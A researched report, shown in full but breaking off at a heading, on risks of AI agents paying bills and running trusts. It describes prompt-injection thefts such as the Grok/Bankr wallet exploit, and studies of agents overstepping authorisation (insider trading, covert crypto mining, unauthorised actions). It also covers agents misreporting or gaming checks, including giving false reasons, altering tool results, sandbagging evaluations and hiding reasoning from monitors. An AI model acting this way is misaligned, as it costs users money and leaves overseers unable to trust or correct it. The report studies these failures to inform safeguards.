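If thousands of households use agents built on the same model, the agents may make the same mistakes at the same time. A change to a popular electricity company's bill could cause errors in all of them on the same morning. A bank that expected a few mistaken payments a day would then have thousands to investigate.

This also affects a trust company that uses one AI system to invest for many families. Let s be the standard deviation of one trust's yearly return, which measures how far the return typically strays from its average. If the company manages n trusts, and the correlation between any two is r, the standard deviation of their average return is

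s × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)r).

If the outcomes of 1,000 trusts are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of their average outcome is about 3% of s, the standard deviation for a single trust, so good and bad outcomes almost cancel out. With a correlation of 0.25, it is about 50% of s, and adding another 1,000 trusts hardly reduces it, because much of the clients' money depends on the same set of judgements by the company.

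Similar trades can also move the market. The sale of Lobstar Wilde's tokens is an extreme example, because one person sold 5% of the supply in a few minutes. According to HodlFM, the value of the whole supply fell to around $600,000 before recovering to more than $8 million. Shares in a large company have many more buyers, but the process is the same. If thousands of agents read the same news and sell at once, the first get a good price and the later ones push it down. Agents told to sell after a 10% fall may then sell too, which lowers the price again.

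A test with a single agent cannot show how a strategy will perform when many agents use it. A strategy may earn 8% a year when one $10,000 account follows it and lose money when a million accounts do, because they all try to make the same trades at the same time. The language models in the European Central Bank's bank-run simulations varied in their behaviour, and Alpha Arena's models reached very different results from the same data. Both findings suggest that a market with several kinds of agent would be less likely to move all at once than one where most people use the same model.

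Developers could reduce the danger by giving a new model to a small share of customers first. If an update that misread a common bill went to 1% of 100,000 households, it would affect 1,000 of them before the developer noticed. Agents that move savings could also spread their transfers over several days. The customer would lose only about $1 a day in interest on $9,000, even at 4%, and the banks would have more time to find the money.

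## Whether an agent serves the person it acts for

An agent that gets every digit right can still send money where its principal would not want it to go. A thief may give it instructions, as with the forged invoice. The company that supplies it may earn more from one choice than from another. Or the agent may do what its user asked in a way she has forbidden, such as paying the electricity bill from savings she told it to leave alone. These failures need separate remedies. A filter that catches every forged invoice does not change a supplier's commissions, and an honest supplier can still sell an agent that oversteps its instructions.

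### Two wallets that strangers emptied

In a 2024 crypto game, an AI agent called Freysa controlled about $50,000 and was instructed never to transfer it. Players paid rising fees to try to persuade it to. After 482 attempts, one player succeeded and took about $47,000, according to PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI's Achilles' Heel, Experts Say*.

The players knew the rules, so nobody lost savings they had entrusted to the agent. But only the model's own refusals protected the money. Seth Geftic of the cybersecurity company Huntress told PYMNTS that this was a known weakness and that AI systems used in finance have safeguards against it. Alexandr Sharilov, chief executive of the crypto company CoinDataFlow, wanted both a person and an AI system to approve each transfer.

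In May 2026 an attacker exploited a live service that lacked such safeguards. Bankr, which moves crypto in response to posts on X, automatically creates a wallet for every account that interacts with it, and it had created one for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes how the attacker tricked Grok and Bankr's own agent into sending him 3 billion DRB tokens, worth between $150,000 and $200,000, from that wallet.

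BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* values the funds at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer and reports that nobody at xAI administered the wallet. About 80% of the money came back. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте* reports that the attacker might keep the rest, worth about $35,000 at that price, as an unofficial reward for finding the flaw.

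Bankr had once blocked its agent from acting on Grok's replies, but its developers did not carry the block over into the latest version, The Insider reports. According to BeInCrypto, the attacker, who did not own the wallet, unlocked its full transfer powers by sending it a membership token. A cap on each transfer or a list of approved recipients could have limited the loss. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* notes that the recovery depended on people cooperating after the transfer rather than on limits set before it. Bankr has since restored the block on Grok's replies.

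Grok only wrote a public reply. Bankr's agent treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and signed the transfer. Mao and colleagues warn about this kind of failure, in which a fault in the part that reads text bypasses the defences of the part that moves money. They see another possible weakness in the Virtuals platform, where an "evaluator" agent judges whether a job is finished before the seller gets paid. Anyone who can mislead the evaluator could collect money for work nobody did.

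### Resisting 99.79% of attacks

Newer models resist outsiders' instructions better, but how well they do so depends on how the instructions arrive. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools or outside content. A payment agent mostly faces outside content, because it reads invoices, emails and shop pages. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, the best of these models, Sol, resisted every attack that came through connected services in OpenAI's tests, but only 91% in tests of function calling, the step at which a model sends a request to other software.

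OpenAI retired both tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because recent models had scored too close to perfect. A newer test uses an automated attacker that hides instructions in third-party content, and resistance to it rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. This matters for ChatGPT Wallet because Astra was the model behind OpenAI's dots when the company described them in late September. The test covers third-party content in general, so it does not measure resistance for bank transfers specifically.

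Freysa refused 481 of 482 attempts, or 99.79%, which happens to be the same score. OpenAI's automated attacks were probably much harder to resist than most of the players' messages, so the two systems are not equally safe. But a high score per attempt offers limited protection when people can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.21% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19% for 100 attempts and 88% for 1,000.

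A thief could also attack many households once each. If he sent one forged invoice to each of 100,000 households, and every agent failed as often as Astra did in the test, about 210 agents would follow his instructions, compared with about 3,770 at the earlier rate. With a cap of $1,000 per payment, he could still collect up to $210,000. Real losses might be lower, because many products ask the user to confirm a payment and OpenAI also monitors Astra's tool use. They might be higher if thieves found a method that the automated attacker had never tried.

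### A commission the customer never sees

The supplier designs the agent, so it doesn't have to get past the agent's defences as a thief would. Suppose a customer asks for the best account for $9,000 of spare cash. One bank pays 5% interest and gives the agent's supplier nothing. Another pays 4.2% and gives the supplier $75 for each new customer. If the agent chooses the 4.2% account, the customer earns $378 in the first year instead of $450. She loses $72, about as much as the supplier gains, and another $72 each further year she stays.

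She is unlikely to notice, because her old checking account paid 0.1%, or $9 a year, so the agent has still made her $369 better off. Neither a spending cap nor a list of approved recipients that included both banks would help her. She would be better off paying the supplier $5 a month, or $60 a year, if it then took no commissions and chose the 5% account.

An agent may work against its user even if its supplier never intended it to. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a system trained to maximise clicks on advertisements can learn to design screens that get users to agree to things they do not understand. A shopping agent trained to maximise its supplier's revenue could learn to prefer sellers that pay commission, even if no engineer wrote that rule.

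Experiments have found strong biases in AI shopping agents, though not always in favour of sponsors. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had AI models shop on a mock website and varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The models tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored, but a product's position on the page strongly affected their choices. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. All the models tested favoured the first offer they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

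A supplier could profit from both biases without changing the model, by charging shops for a place at the top of the list or for a faster connection. However, neither experiment gave the agent's developer a share of the sale, so neither shows whether agents favour their makers' own products.

An auditor could test whether commissions influence an agent's choices by giving it the same request twice and changing only which seller pays the commission. If the choice never followed the commission in 300 pairs, the auditor could be 95% confident that it would do so in no more than 1% of similar cases. This test would miss a preference for particular sellers that the model learned in training. To find that, the auditor would have to compare the agent's choices with the best offers available at the time.

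Disclosure is a weaker remedy. Benthall and Shekman cite Aguirre and colleagues, who say that AI systems should clearly tell users about conflicts of interest, even legal ones. A notice about the $75 would warn the customer, but she would save $72 only if she could also find the 5% account.

### Forbidden routes to a profit

An agent can break its user's rules even when no thief or sponsor is involved. In an early demonstration in 2023, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had GPT-4 act as a stock trader for an invented company under pressure to make money. Management had made clear that it disapproved of insider trading, but when the model received a tip about an unannounced merger, it traded on the tip in about three-quarters of the runs and then usually gave its manager a false reason for the trade. Stronger instructions against illegal conduct made this less common but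 did not stop it.

The trade was disloyal even if it made the company money, because it exposed the company to prosecution against its managers' wishes, and the false report kept them from doing anything about it. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the researchers designed the situation to bring out this behaviour, so the result does not show how often today's agents would do the same.

Agents that set prices can also break the rules in pursuit of profit. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. Prices settled above the competitive level even though the models were not told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. If a shop owner told her agent to protect her profits, it might charge her customers more than she intended.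 Customers also lost money in the vending-machine simulation, where Claude Opus 5 left refunds unpaid.

Agents have also made false reports outside simulated businesses. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of a 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators reviewed, agents had altered the results their tools returned. During training, OpenAI also saw an agent write a summary that proposed inventing missing historical data and hiding this from the user. None of these agents was paying household bills, but an agent that was could falsify an "all bills paid" message just as easily.

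### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's models have not become steadily better at staying within their instructions. NeuralTrust reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions, including moving login credentials, more often than GPT-5.5, and that OpenAI blamed the model's greater persistence. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions or get around controls in realistic browsing and office tests. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

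A different test put the two models in the opposite order. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. A household's agent would have little reason to attack a software supplier, so OpenAI's browsing tests are probably the better guide to how it would behave, although OpenAI was testing its own product.

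The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Mint reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done.

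The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes progress against "model laziness", in which a model stops before the work is complete, and reports Jain's view that persistence and staying in scope are hard to balance. Suppose a customer's card fails when her agent tries to pay a $140 electricity bill. If the agent gives up, she pays a late fee. A more persistent agent might ignore her instructions and pay from the savings account that holds her rent money. If it then reports only that the bill is paid, she may not find out that it used the rent money until the rent is due.

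Her bank could prevent the payment by denying the agent access to the savings account. An incomplete report is harder to prevent, because no simple rule can identify everything the agent should have mentioned. The bank's statement is better evidence of what happened to her money than the agent's message.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model for complex professional work, including building financial models. The release suggests OpenAI thought the new model met its standard, but a customer cannot learn from it how often the model oversteps or how much overstepping the standard allows. The problem may return, since Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic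 found some unreleased models harder to control.

### Six steps towards a fiduciary AI

Benthall and Shekman describe a six-step procedure that a company with fiduciary duties could use to design or audit an AI system to comply with those duties. The procedure can be applied to software that helps run the grandmother's trust.

1. **Context.** The designer establishes what role the system plays and which rules come with that role. Software that invests the trust's money has to follow the rules on trust investments, while a shopping assistant does not.
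2. **Identification.** The designer names the principals. Here they are the two grandchildren, even though their father, as trustee, operates the software.
3. **Assessment.** The designer works out what would be good for the grandchildren as beneficiaries, using data, their own statements or a legal standard.
4. **Aggregation.** If their interests conflict, the designer decides how to combine them and whether a duty such as impartiality applies.
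5. **Loyalty.** The designer makes the system pursue the interests identified in the earlier steps, and adds narrower rules, such as a ban on conflicts of interest.
6. **Care.** The designer takes the precautions that a prudent specialist would take against foreseeable harm.

The order is useful because it makes the designer say whom the system serves before anyone trains it. A developer that named the grandchildren as the only principals would struggle to justify taking a commission from an investment fund.

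An agent can breach confidentiality without moving any money. Ancell (2026) reports in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* that an agent exposed chief executive Shane Mac's bank balances and spending in his company's messaging app. Several agents had been sharing one cloud computer. Read-only access would not have prevented this, because the agent only had to see the data to reveal it.

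### Orders and best interests

Lawyers disagree about whether loyalty means following a person's orders or acting in her best interests. Benthall and Shekman prefer best interests for AI systems, because instructions are always incomplete and a system's design can manipulate the users who give them. Their example is an email provider that briefly keeps deleted messages in case the user deleted them by accident. Similarly, a payment agent could hold an unusual $5,000 transfer for a day, even if its user had asked to send it immediately.

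However, an agent that is allowed to depart from instructions for its user's own good has an excuse to act outside its scope, which OpenAI did not want GPT-6.1 Astra to do. A reasonable compromise would be to let the agent delay a payment or ask a question when it detects a problem, but never spend more or use another account. Benthall and Shekman similarly suggest that a system could ask its principals for more information if it finds that its goal does not cover the situation.

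The goal a user gives an agent often leaves out something she wants. A user who tells an agent to lower her bills probably wants to keep her home insurance, but an agent that only counts savings could cancel the policy and report that it had saved her $1,200 a year. If the house then burned down, the loss could be hundreds of times the saving. Benthall and Shekman cite a mathematical result that when a system's goal omits part of what people want, its behaviour can do arbitrarily large harm.

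Developers could try to fill the gaps by inferring what people want from their behaviour. In the standard model that Benthall and Shekman describe, the value of taking action a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + βE[V(s′)].

Here r is the immediate benefit, V(s′) is the value of the situation that follows, E is the average over what might happen, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the person cares about the future. Suppose a customer turns down an offer to put away $300 now and receive $330 in a year. If she cares only about the amounts, β must be below 300/330, or about 0.91, so she is fairly impatient. But she may be patient and need the $300 for an emergency. An agent could not tell which was true from her choice alone, and it might urge her to save money she needed.

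People also make choices that are bad for them, and may want a fiduciary for that reason. An agent that learned from a gambler's spending might conclude that he wanted to gamble. Benthall and Shekman recommend combining several kinds of evidence, such as behaviour, stated preferences and measures of well-being. They advise against letting a system keep revising its idea of people's interests during use, because someone could manipulate what it learns.

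A legal standard such as the prudent investor rule can make the problem easier, because software can follow it more easily than it can work out what each beneficiary values. Under that rule, a trustee looks for a good return at a suitable level of risk and does not necessarily have to sell shares that one beneficiary dislikes for political reasons. But the rule is about investing, so it doesn't help with questions such as whether a grandchild should take a gap year.

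Fiduciary duties are broad because no contract can cover every decision in advance. Courts fill the gaps by reviewing what the fiduciary did. A complete specification of loyalty would therefore have to anticipate every case a judge might otherwise decide. Benthall and Shekman describe their procedure as at best necessary, and never sufficient, for complying with the law, and they do not claim that it specifies loyalty completely.

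### Checking an agent's promises

Some parts of loyalty are easy to check. Hua and colleagues distinguish objective rules, such as never sending money to a particular account, from subjective ones, such as never sending money to people the user dislikes. They built a system that checks objective rules against a record of the agent's actions. A rule might forbid payments to merchants outside an approved list, or destructive actions without the user's permission. The software around the model makes the record, so the check does not depend on what the agent says it did.

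The researchers tested the system on three sets of simulated agent tasks. They had to label 388 runs themselves, partly because existing tests often check whether the agent reached the right result and can miss rules it broke on the way. The system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. Many of the missed violations depended on information that appeared only in conversation, such as the user's permission for an action. When the researchers changed the agents' software to record such information in a structured form, detection rose to 79.8%.

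False alarms would make the system difficult to use at scale. With the improved records, its false-positive rate was 7.4%. At that rate, if 100 of 10,000 runs contained a violation, the system would catch about 80 of the violations and raise about 733 false alarms, so only about one alarm in ten would be real. A trust company would need people to investigate the alarms.

Testing an agent before release has a different weakness, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. Astra was also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, but it also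 warns that seeing no failures in testing does not establish that a model will be reliable in other settings.

Records of real payments avoid this problem, but only for rules that software can check. If a trust company promised that its AI system would never buy funds run by the system's developer, a program could compare every purchase with a list of those funds. But a program couldn't check a promise to put the grandchildren's interests first. Someone would have to examine why the system paid for one thing and refused another.

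## Whether payments can be tested, checked or reversed

Programmers can let an AI agent make mistakes because they can usually undo them. They run its code in a sandbox, a test environment where the code can't affect anything outside, and if it deletes the wrong file, they restore a saved copy. A payment also changes somebody else's account, so if an agent sends a stranger $5,000, restoring the agent's files will not bring the money back.

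Most of what people know about AI agents comes from work that is easier to undo than payments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents that the company's customers had built on its Claude models. Nearly half involved software engineering, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades among them were real.

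### What a sandbox leaves out

A payment sandbox can copy a bank's screens and error messages, but it doesn't involve real people. A real builder, for example, might send a corrected invoice, dispute the amount or keep an overpayment. Thieves also have no reason to attack a sandbox, so its designers have to guess what thieves would try.

The agent may also notice that the money is not real. Payment companies publish the fake card numbers they use for testing, and a model may have seen them in its training data. It might then behave differently than it would with real money, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly in an evaluation. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, also warns that current sandboxes may not contain highly capable systems, so a developer should keep real card details out of the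 sandbox.

Trusts are also hard to test because they last so long. If the grandmother's trust lasts 20 years and the trust company adopts a new model every six months, 40 models will work on it, and none will have a 20-year record. A simulation can cover 20 years in an afternoon, but somebody has to invent the illnesses, tax changes and family quarrels. Even with real events, it may take a decade to learn whether paying for a gap year was a good idea.

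### Dry runs, test networks and small balances

A dry run is the cheapest useful test. The agent prepares payments for a household's real bills, and software records each instruction without sending it. The family pays the bills as usual and compares its payments with the recorded instructions. This would reveal misread amounts and duplicate payments only if the test is long enough. If the agent gets 0.5% of payments wrong, a three-month dry run of 90 payments has a 64% chance of showing no errors.

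Developers can use test systems to check what happens after the agent sends a payment instruction. Many blockchains have a test network that uses worthless tokens, and card processors offer test modes. For example, a developer can cut the connection halfway through a test payment and see whether the agent pays twice.

An agent can try real payments from an account holding $50. This tests it against real checkouts and fraud filters, and the family can lose no more than $50. But success with small payments is weak evidence about large ones, because a thief has little reason to attack such a small account, and a bank that accepts a $5 payment may block one for $5,000.

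Shavit and colleagues suggest testing each part of a task separately, perhaps starting with risky actions such as financial transactions. They describe a developer who divided an agent's work into gathering information, calculating and reasoning. The parts can still fail in combination. An agent that gets each of the five steps in paying a bill right 99.9% of the time will pay about 99.5% of bills correctly, which would still leave most households with an error each year. Shavit and colleagues conclude that there are few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use.

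### Trials run by a regulator

Regulators also use the word "sandbox" for supervised trials of new products, which may involve real customers. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs one such trial, AI Live Testing. Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's data science unit, says firms test AI services in real-world conditions with the regulator's support and oversight.

The first group of firms joined the FCA's trials in October 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA (2026) then chose eight more, including Barclays, UBS and the payments company GoCardless, which began testing in April 2026. Their tests include payments made by AI agents. Retail Banker International (2026) reports that the trials take place in a controlled live market with real customers, which is what simulations most lack. But the trials last months, so they cannot show how an agent would manage a trust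 over decades.

The results published in 2026 are limited. On 19 October the FCA released *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn partly from AI Live Testing. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) counts 20 brief case studies in the collection and describes them as illustrative. Some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Others introduced AI tools before setting up clear governance, so staff had no clear way to raise problems.

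The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) says that the FCA expects firms to test their systems under stress, keep a fallback and report near misses as well as serious failures. Near misses are useful evidence because a mistaken $5,000 payment that a bank clerk happens to catch reveals the same fault as one that goes through.

Case studies cannot establish how often agents make wrong payments. The FCA plans to publish its evaluation of the second group in the first quarter of 2027. Even then, firms may have little experience of agents paying on their own. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes an October survey by the Bank of England and the FCA that 105 firms answered in full. Of those firms, 80% had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out.

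### One mistaken $5,000 payment

When testing fails to prevent a mistake, the customer has to try to recover the money. For example, she might hire a roofing company and ask her agent to pay the $5,000 deposit. If the agent pays another company with almost the same name and she notices two days later, her options depend partly on settlement finality, the point after which the system that carried a payment can no longer cancel it.

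| How the agent paid | Who can stop the payment | Who can return the money |
|---|---|---|
| Card | The company, until it submits the charge, often the same day | The company, by a refund, or the card networks' dispute process, generally within 120 days |
| US bank debit | The company, until its bank sends the debit, or the customer's bank, until it takes the money | The company, by reversing an error within five banking days, or the customer's bank, within about 60 days if the debit was unauthorised |
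| Wire | The customer's bank, until it sends the wire | The recipient's bank, if it agrees |
| Instant payment | The customer's bank, until it sends the payment, usually within seconds | The recipient's bank, if it agrees |
| Crypto transfer | Whoever controls the wallet, until the transfer goes to the network | The recipient |

The card gives her the best chance of recovering the deposit. An honest company would refund it, and if this one refused, she could ask her card issuer to dispute the charge because she had received no roofing work. The dispute needs a reason the card network recognises. Her case would be weaker if the agent had ordered the wrong tiles and they had arrived as described.

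US bank debits travel over the ACH network, which banks also use for direct deposits of wages. According to a presentation by Macha, a US payments association, a payment can be reversed only if it was a duplicate, involved the wrong person or company, was for the wrong amount, or went through on the wrong date. Nacha, the association that writes the network's rules, explains in *Reversals and Enforcement* that these limits are meant to prevent improper reversals.

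The debit by the wrong roofer may not meet any of these conditions, because the company meant to collect $5,000 from this customer and did so. The company could still choose to send the money back as a new payment. Her bank could return the debit if it was unauthorised, but whether a debit arranged by her own agent counts as unauthorised is a legal question.

She would have a better case if the agent had sent the money from her bank over the same network, because the payment would have gone to a company she did not intend to pay. After two days she would still be in time for a reversal, though it could fail if the company had emptied its account.

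Being tricked by a forged invoice is not one of the four errors. Her bank could still ask the recipient's bank to return the money, as it could after missing the five-day deadline. Under Nacha's *ACH Operations Bulletin #1-2024* (2024), from 1 April 2025 the recipient's bank must report the status of such a request within 10 banking days, but it does not have to return the money.

Wires and instant payments give her less protection. A wire sent through the Federal Reserve's Fedwire, or an instant payment sent through its FedNow, is final once the Fed has credited the recipient's bank. Instant payments on the privately run RTP network are also final. Her bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient's bank may refuse, and after two days a thief would probably have moved it.

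A customer who pays in crypto may have no bank to ask for a reversal. Bitcoin adds a block of transactions to its record about every ten minutes, and recipients of large sums often wait an hour, after which a reversal is extremely unlikely. The customer can then only ask the recipient to return the money, if she can find out who it is. The attacker who emptied the Grok wallet returned most of the money, but a victim cannot rely on that happening.

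An agent paying a new company should therefore use a card when it can. If the roofer adds a 3% card fee, the customer pays $150 for the right to dispute a $5,000 charge. That seems reasonable for a first payment, but probably not for the tenth to a roofer she knows.

### Why crypto removes the usual corrections

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that crypto and smart contracts allow AI agents to cause new kinds of harm. Smart contracts are programs stored on a blockchain that can hold crypto and pay it out automatically. The paper bases its argument on four properties of these systems.

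- **Sovereignty.** No bank or government controls transfers, so there is generally nobody who can freeze an account or halt a payment.
- **Immutability.** Nobody can ordinarily change a confirmed transaction or the code of a smart contract.
- **Pseudonymity.** Accounts belong to addresses rather than named people, which makes the recipient hard to identify.
- **Trustless transactions.** A smart contract pays as soon as its conditions are met, so strangers can do business without trusting each other.

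The first three matter most for the mistaken deposit. To correct a mistake, a bank typically identifies the recipient, freezes any remaining money and arranges its return. With crypto, each of these steps may be impossible.

The fourth property matters more when an agent does harm on purpose. In Marino and Juels's example, an owner tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it likes, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract could keep taking victims' money after the owner shuts the agent down. Investigators might never connect it to the agent. The agent could also use the proceeds to hire criminals through a contract that guarantees payment. Marino and Juels call these three dangers autonomy, anonymity and automaticity.

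The pyramid scheme is hypothetical, but the paper also describes real incidents. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine crypto, although nobody had told it to. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending about $100,000 in crypto.

Marino and Juels contrast crypto with traditional finance, where banks can often reverse transactions. The difference is smaller for wires and instant payments, which are also final. But a wire goes to a bank that has identified its customer, so the police or a court can start with that bank.

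The paper acknowledges that the four properties do not always hold. Exchanges can identify customers who turn crypto into ordinary money, as Denton also argued. Companies that issue stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a steady value, can freeze them. Users of the Ethereum blockchain have rolled it back at least once, undoing earlier transactions. But they will not roll it back to recover one roofing deposit, and a stablecoin issuer is unlikely to freeze tokens because an agent picked the wrong company.

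Critics could also object that these are familiar crypto crimes carried out by software. Marino and Juels reply that agents can operate at great scale, make errors and pursue goals their owners never intended. This is a good reason to expect more harm, but it does not clearly show that the harm is of a new kind. Their strongest example is a smart contract that keeps doing damage after the agent that created it has been switched off, although a person could also write such a contract.

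Proposed research on AI agents and cryptocurrency covers several safeguards. Developers would test agents before release for a tendency to create fraudulent contracts or hide transfers. They would also test agents that have no crypto tools, since an agent might learn to use crypto on its own. Other proposals include spending limits, wallets that need a person's signature, kill switches for smart contracts and monitoring for signs of agent activity.

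The paper also proposes reversible transactions, which would help with honest mistakes but make the recipient wait. If a customer could cancel a payment for three days, a sensible roofer would wait until that period ended before buying materials. Finally, crypto platforms could require a person to approve unusual transfers, perhaps with a face scan. Marino and Juels warn that an agent might deceive that person into approving whatever it asks for.

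### How carefully people approve

An agent may not need to deceive anyone, because people often approve requests without reading them properly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily, and approval fatigue is the loss of attention as requests pile up. The most detailed recent measurements come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless.

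Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can explain the decline, but not why testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands early on.

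An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring commands to pass both checks would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working on someone else's project. A customer would probably look more carefully at $5,000 leaving her own account than at a line of code. But the wrong roofer's name looks almost right, so she could read the whole screen and still approve the payment. The study is a poor guide to the exact rate for payments, but it is good evidence that people don't always check carefully before they press an approval button.

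Many users stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission requests or told the software not to ask again about a common type of command. Its earlier study of agent autonomy found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Anthropic found that experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. The company interprets this as a change from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That works well for code because a programmer can often repair the damage, but a customer would have to interrupt an instant payment within seconds.

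Users paid more attention to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Some rejections may have been a matter of taste, so the higher figure does not prove better judgement. Still, it suggests that a household might do better with one list of the week's bills, where a duplicate payment is easier to notice, than with a separate request for each.

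### Approving every payment, approving some, or waiting

If a trust company employee has to approve all 200 payments that her AI agent prepares in a day, three-quarters of her approvals will come after the fiftieth. Anthropic's testers were catching about one dangerous command in 20 by that point. Carefully checking each payment against the original invoice might take five minutes, or almost 17 hours for all 200.

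If software sends her only payments that are above $1,000 or go to new recipients, she might have 10 to check. She could check those properly in 50 minutes and compare the roofer's account number with the one on the signed contract. Shavit and colleagues emphasise that people need enough context to understand what they are approving, and she would have time to find it.

However, nobody would look at the other 190 payments. A thief who controlled an approved recipient's account could take $5,000 in six payments of about $833, so the company would also need a limit on the total. Unusual payments are harder to define than large ones, and a language model that flags them may miss some. Shavit and colleagues warn that a malicious instruction that takes over an agent could also take over an AI system monitoring it, which is another reason to keep the limits in ordinary software.

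A delay gives people time to notice a mistake without requiring them to approve anything. The bank accepts the agent's instruction, tells the customer and sends the money a few days later unless she cancels. In the roofing example, the customer noticed the mistake after two days, so a one-day delay would have been too short, but a three-day delay would have let her stop even a wire transfer.

If she has a chance q of noticing the mistake on any given day, her chance of noticing within d days is

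1 − (1 − q)ᵈ.

If q, her chance of noticing the mistake on any given day, is 20%, a one-day delay gives her a 20% chance of catching it, three days give 49%, and a week gives 79%. These figures assume that her daily chance stays the same, but people may forget a message they ignored on the first day. The message should come from the bank, not the agent, because an agent that has confused two roofers will report that it is paying the right one.

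Delaying a $5,000 payment for three days costs about $1.64 in interest at 4%. Delay is a bigger problem for urgent payments, because an emergency plumber may refuse to wait. An automatic exception for urgent bills would be easy to abuse, since thieves often claim that a payment is urgent. A better rule would send small payments to known recipients immediately and hold large payments and any payment to a new recipient, unless a person has checked the details and released the money early.

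Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This could stop a payment to a thief, but it could not prevent an honest mistake about which roofer to pay.

Shavit and colleagues raise the possibility of a much shorter delay, a minimum review time before a person can approve a costly action. They leave open whether it would stop people from approving actions without checking them. A customer who has to wait 30 seconds may read what is on the screen or ignore it until the time is up.

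Longer delays are easier to use in a trust, where the family may know the date of a school bill months ahead. The grandmother's son could have the agent schedule each payment two weeks in advance, with the bank notifying both him and the children's mother. If the software were the trustee, as Reyes proposes, a protector or another adult would have to read those notices for the delay to help stop a mistaken payment.

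## Whether an AI can judge between heirs

A payment can be properly approved and reach the right account but still be unfair to another heir. Inheritance work includes four tasks that software might take over: calculating shares, interpreting a will, choosing between beneficiaries and settling disputes. Researchers have tested language models closely on calculation and a little on interpreting legal documents. Both sides of the debate over using AI for the other two tasks rely mostly on legal argument and examples.

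### Calculating fixed shares

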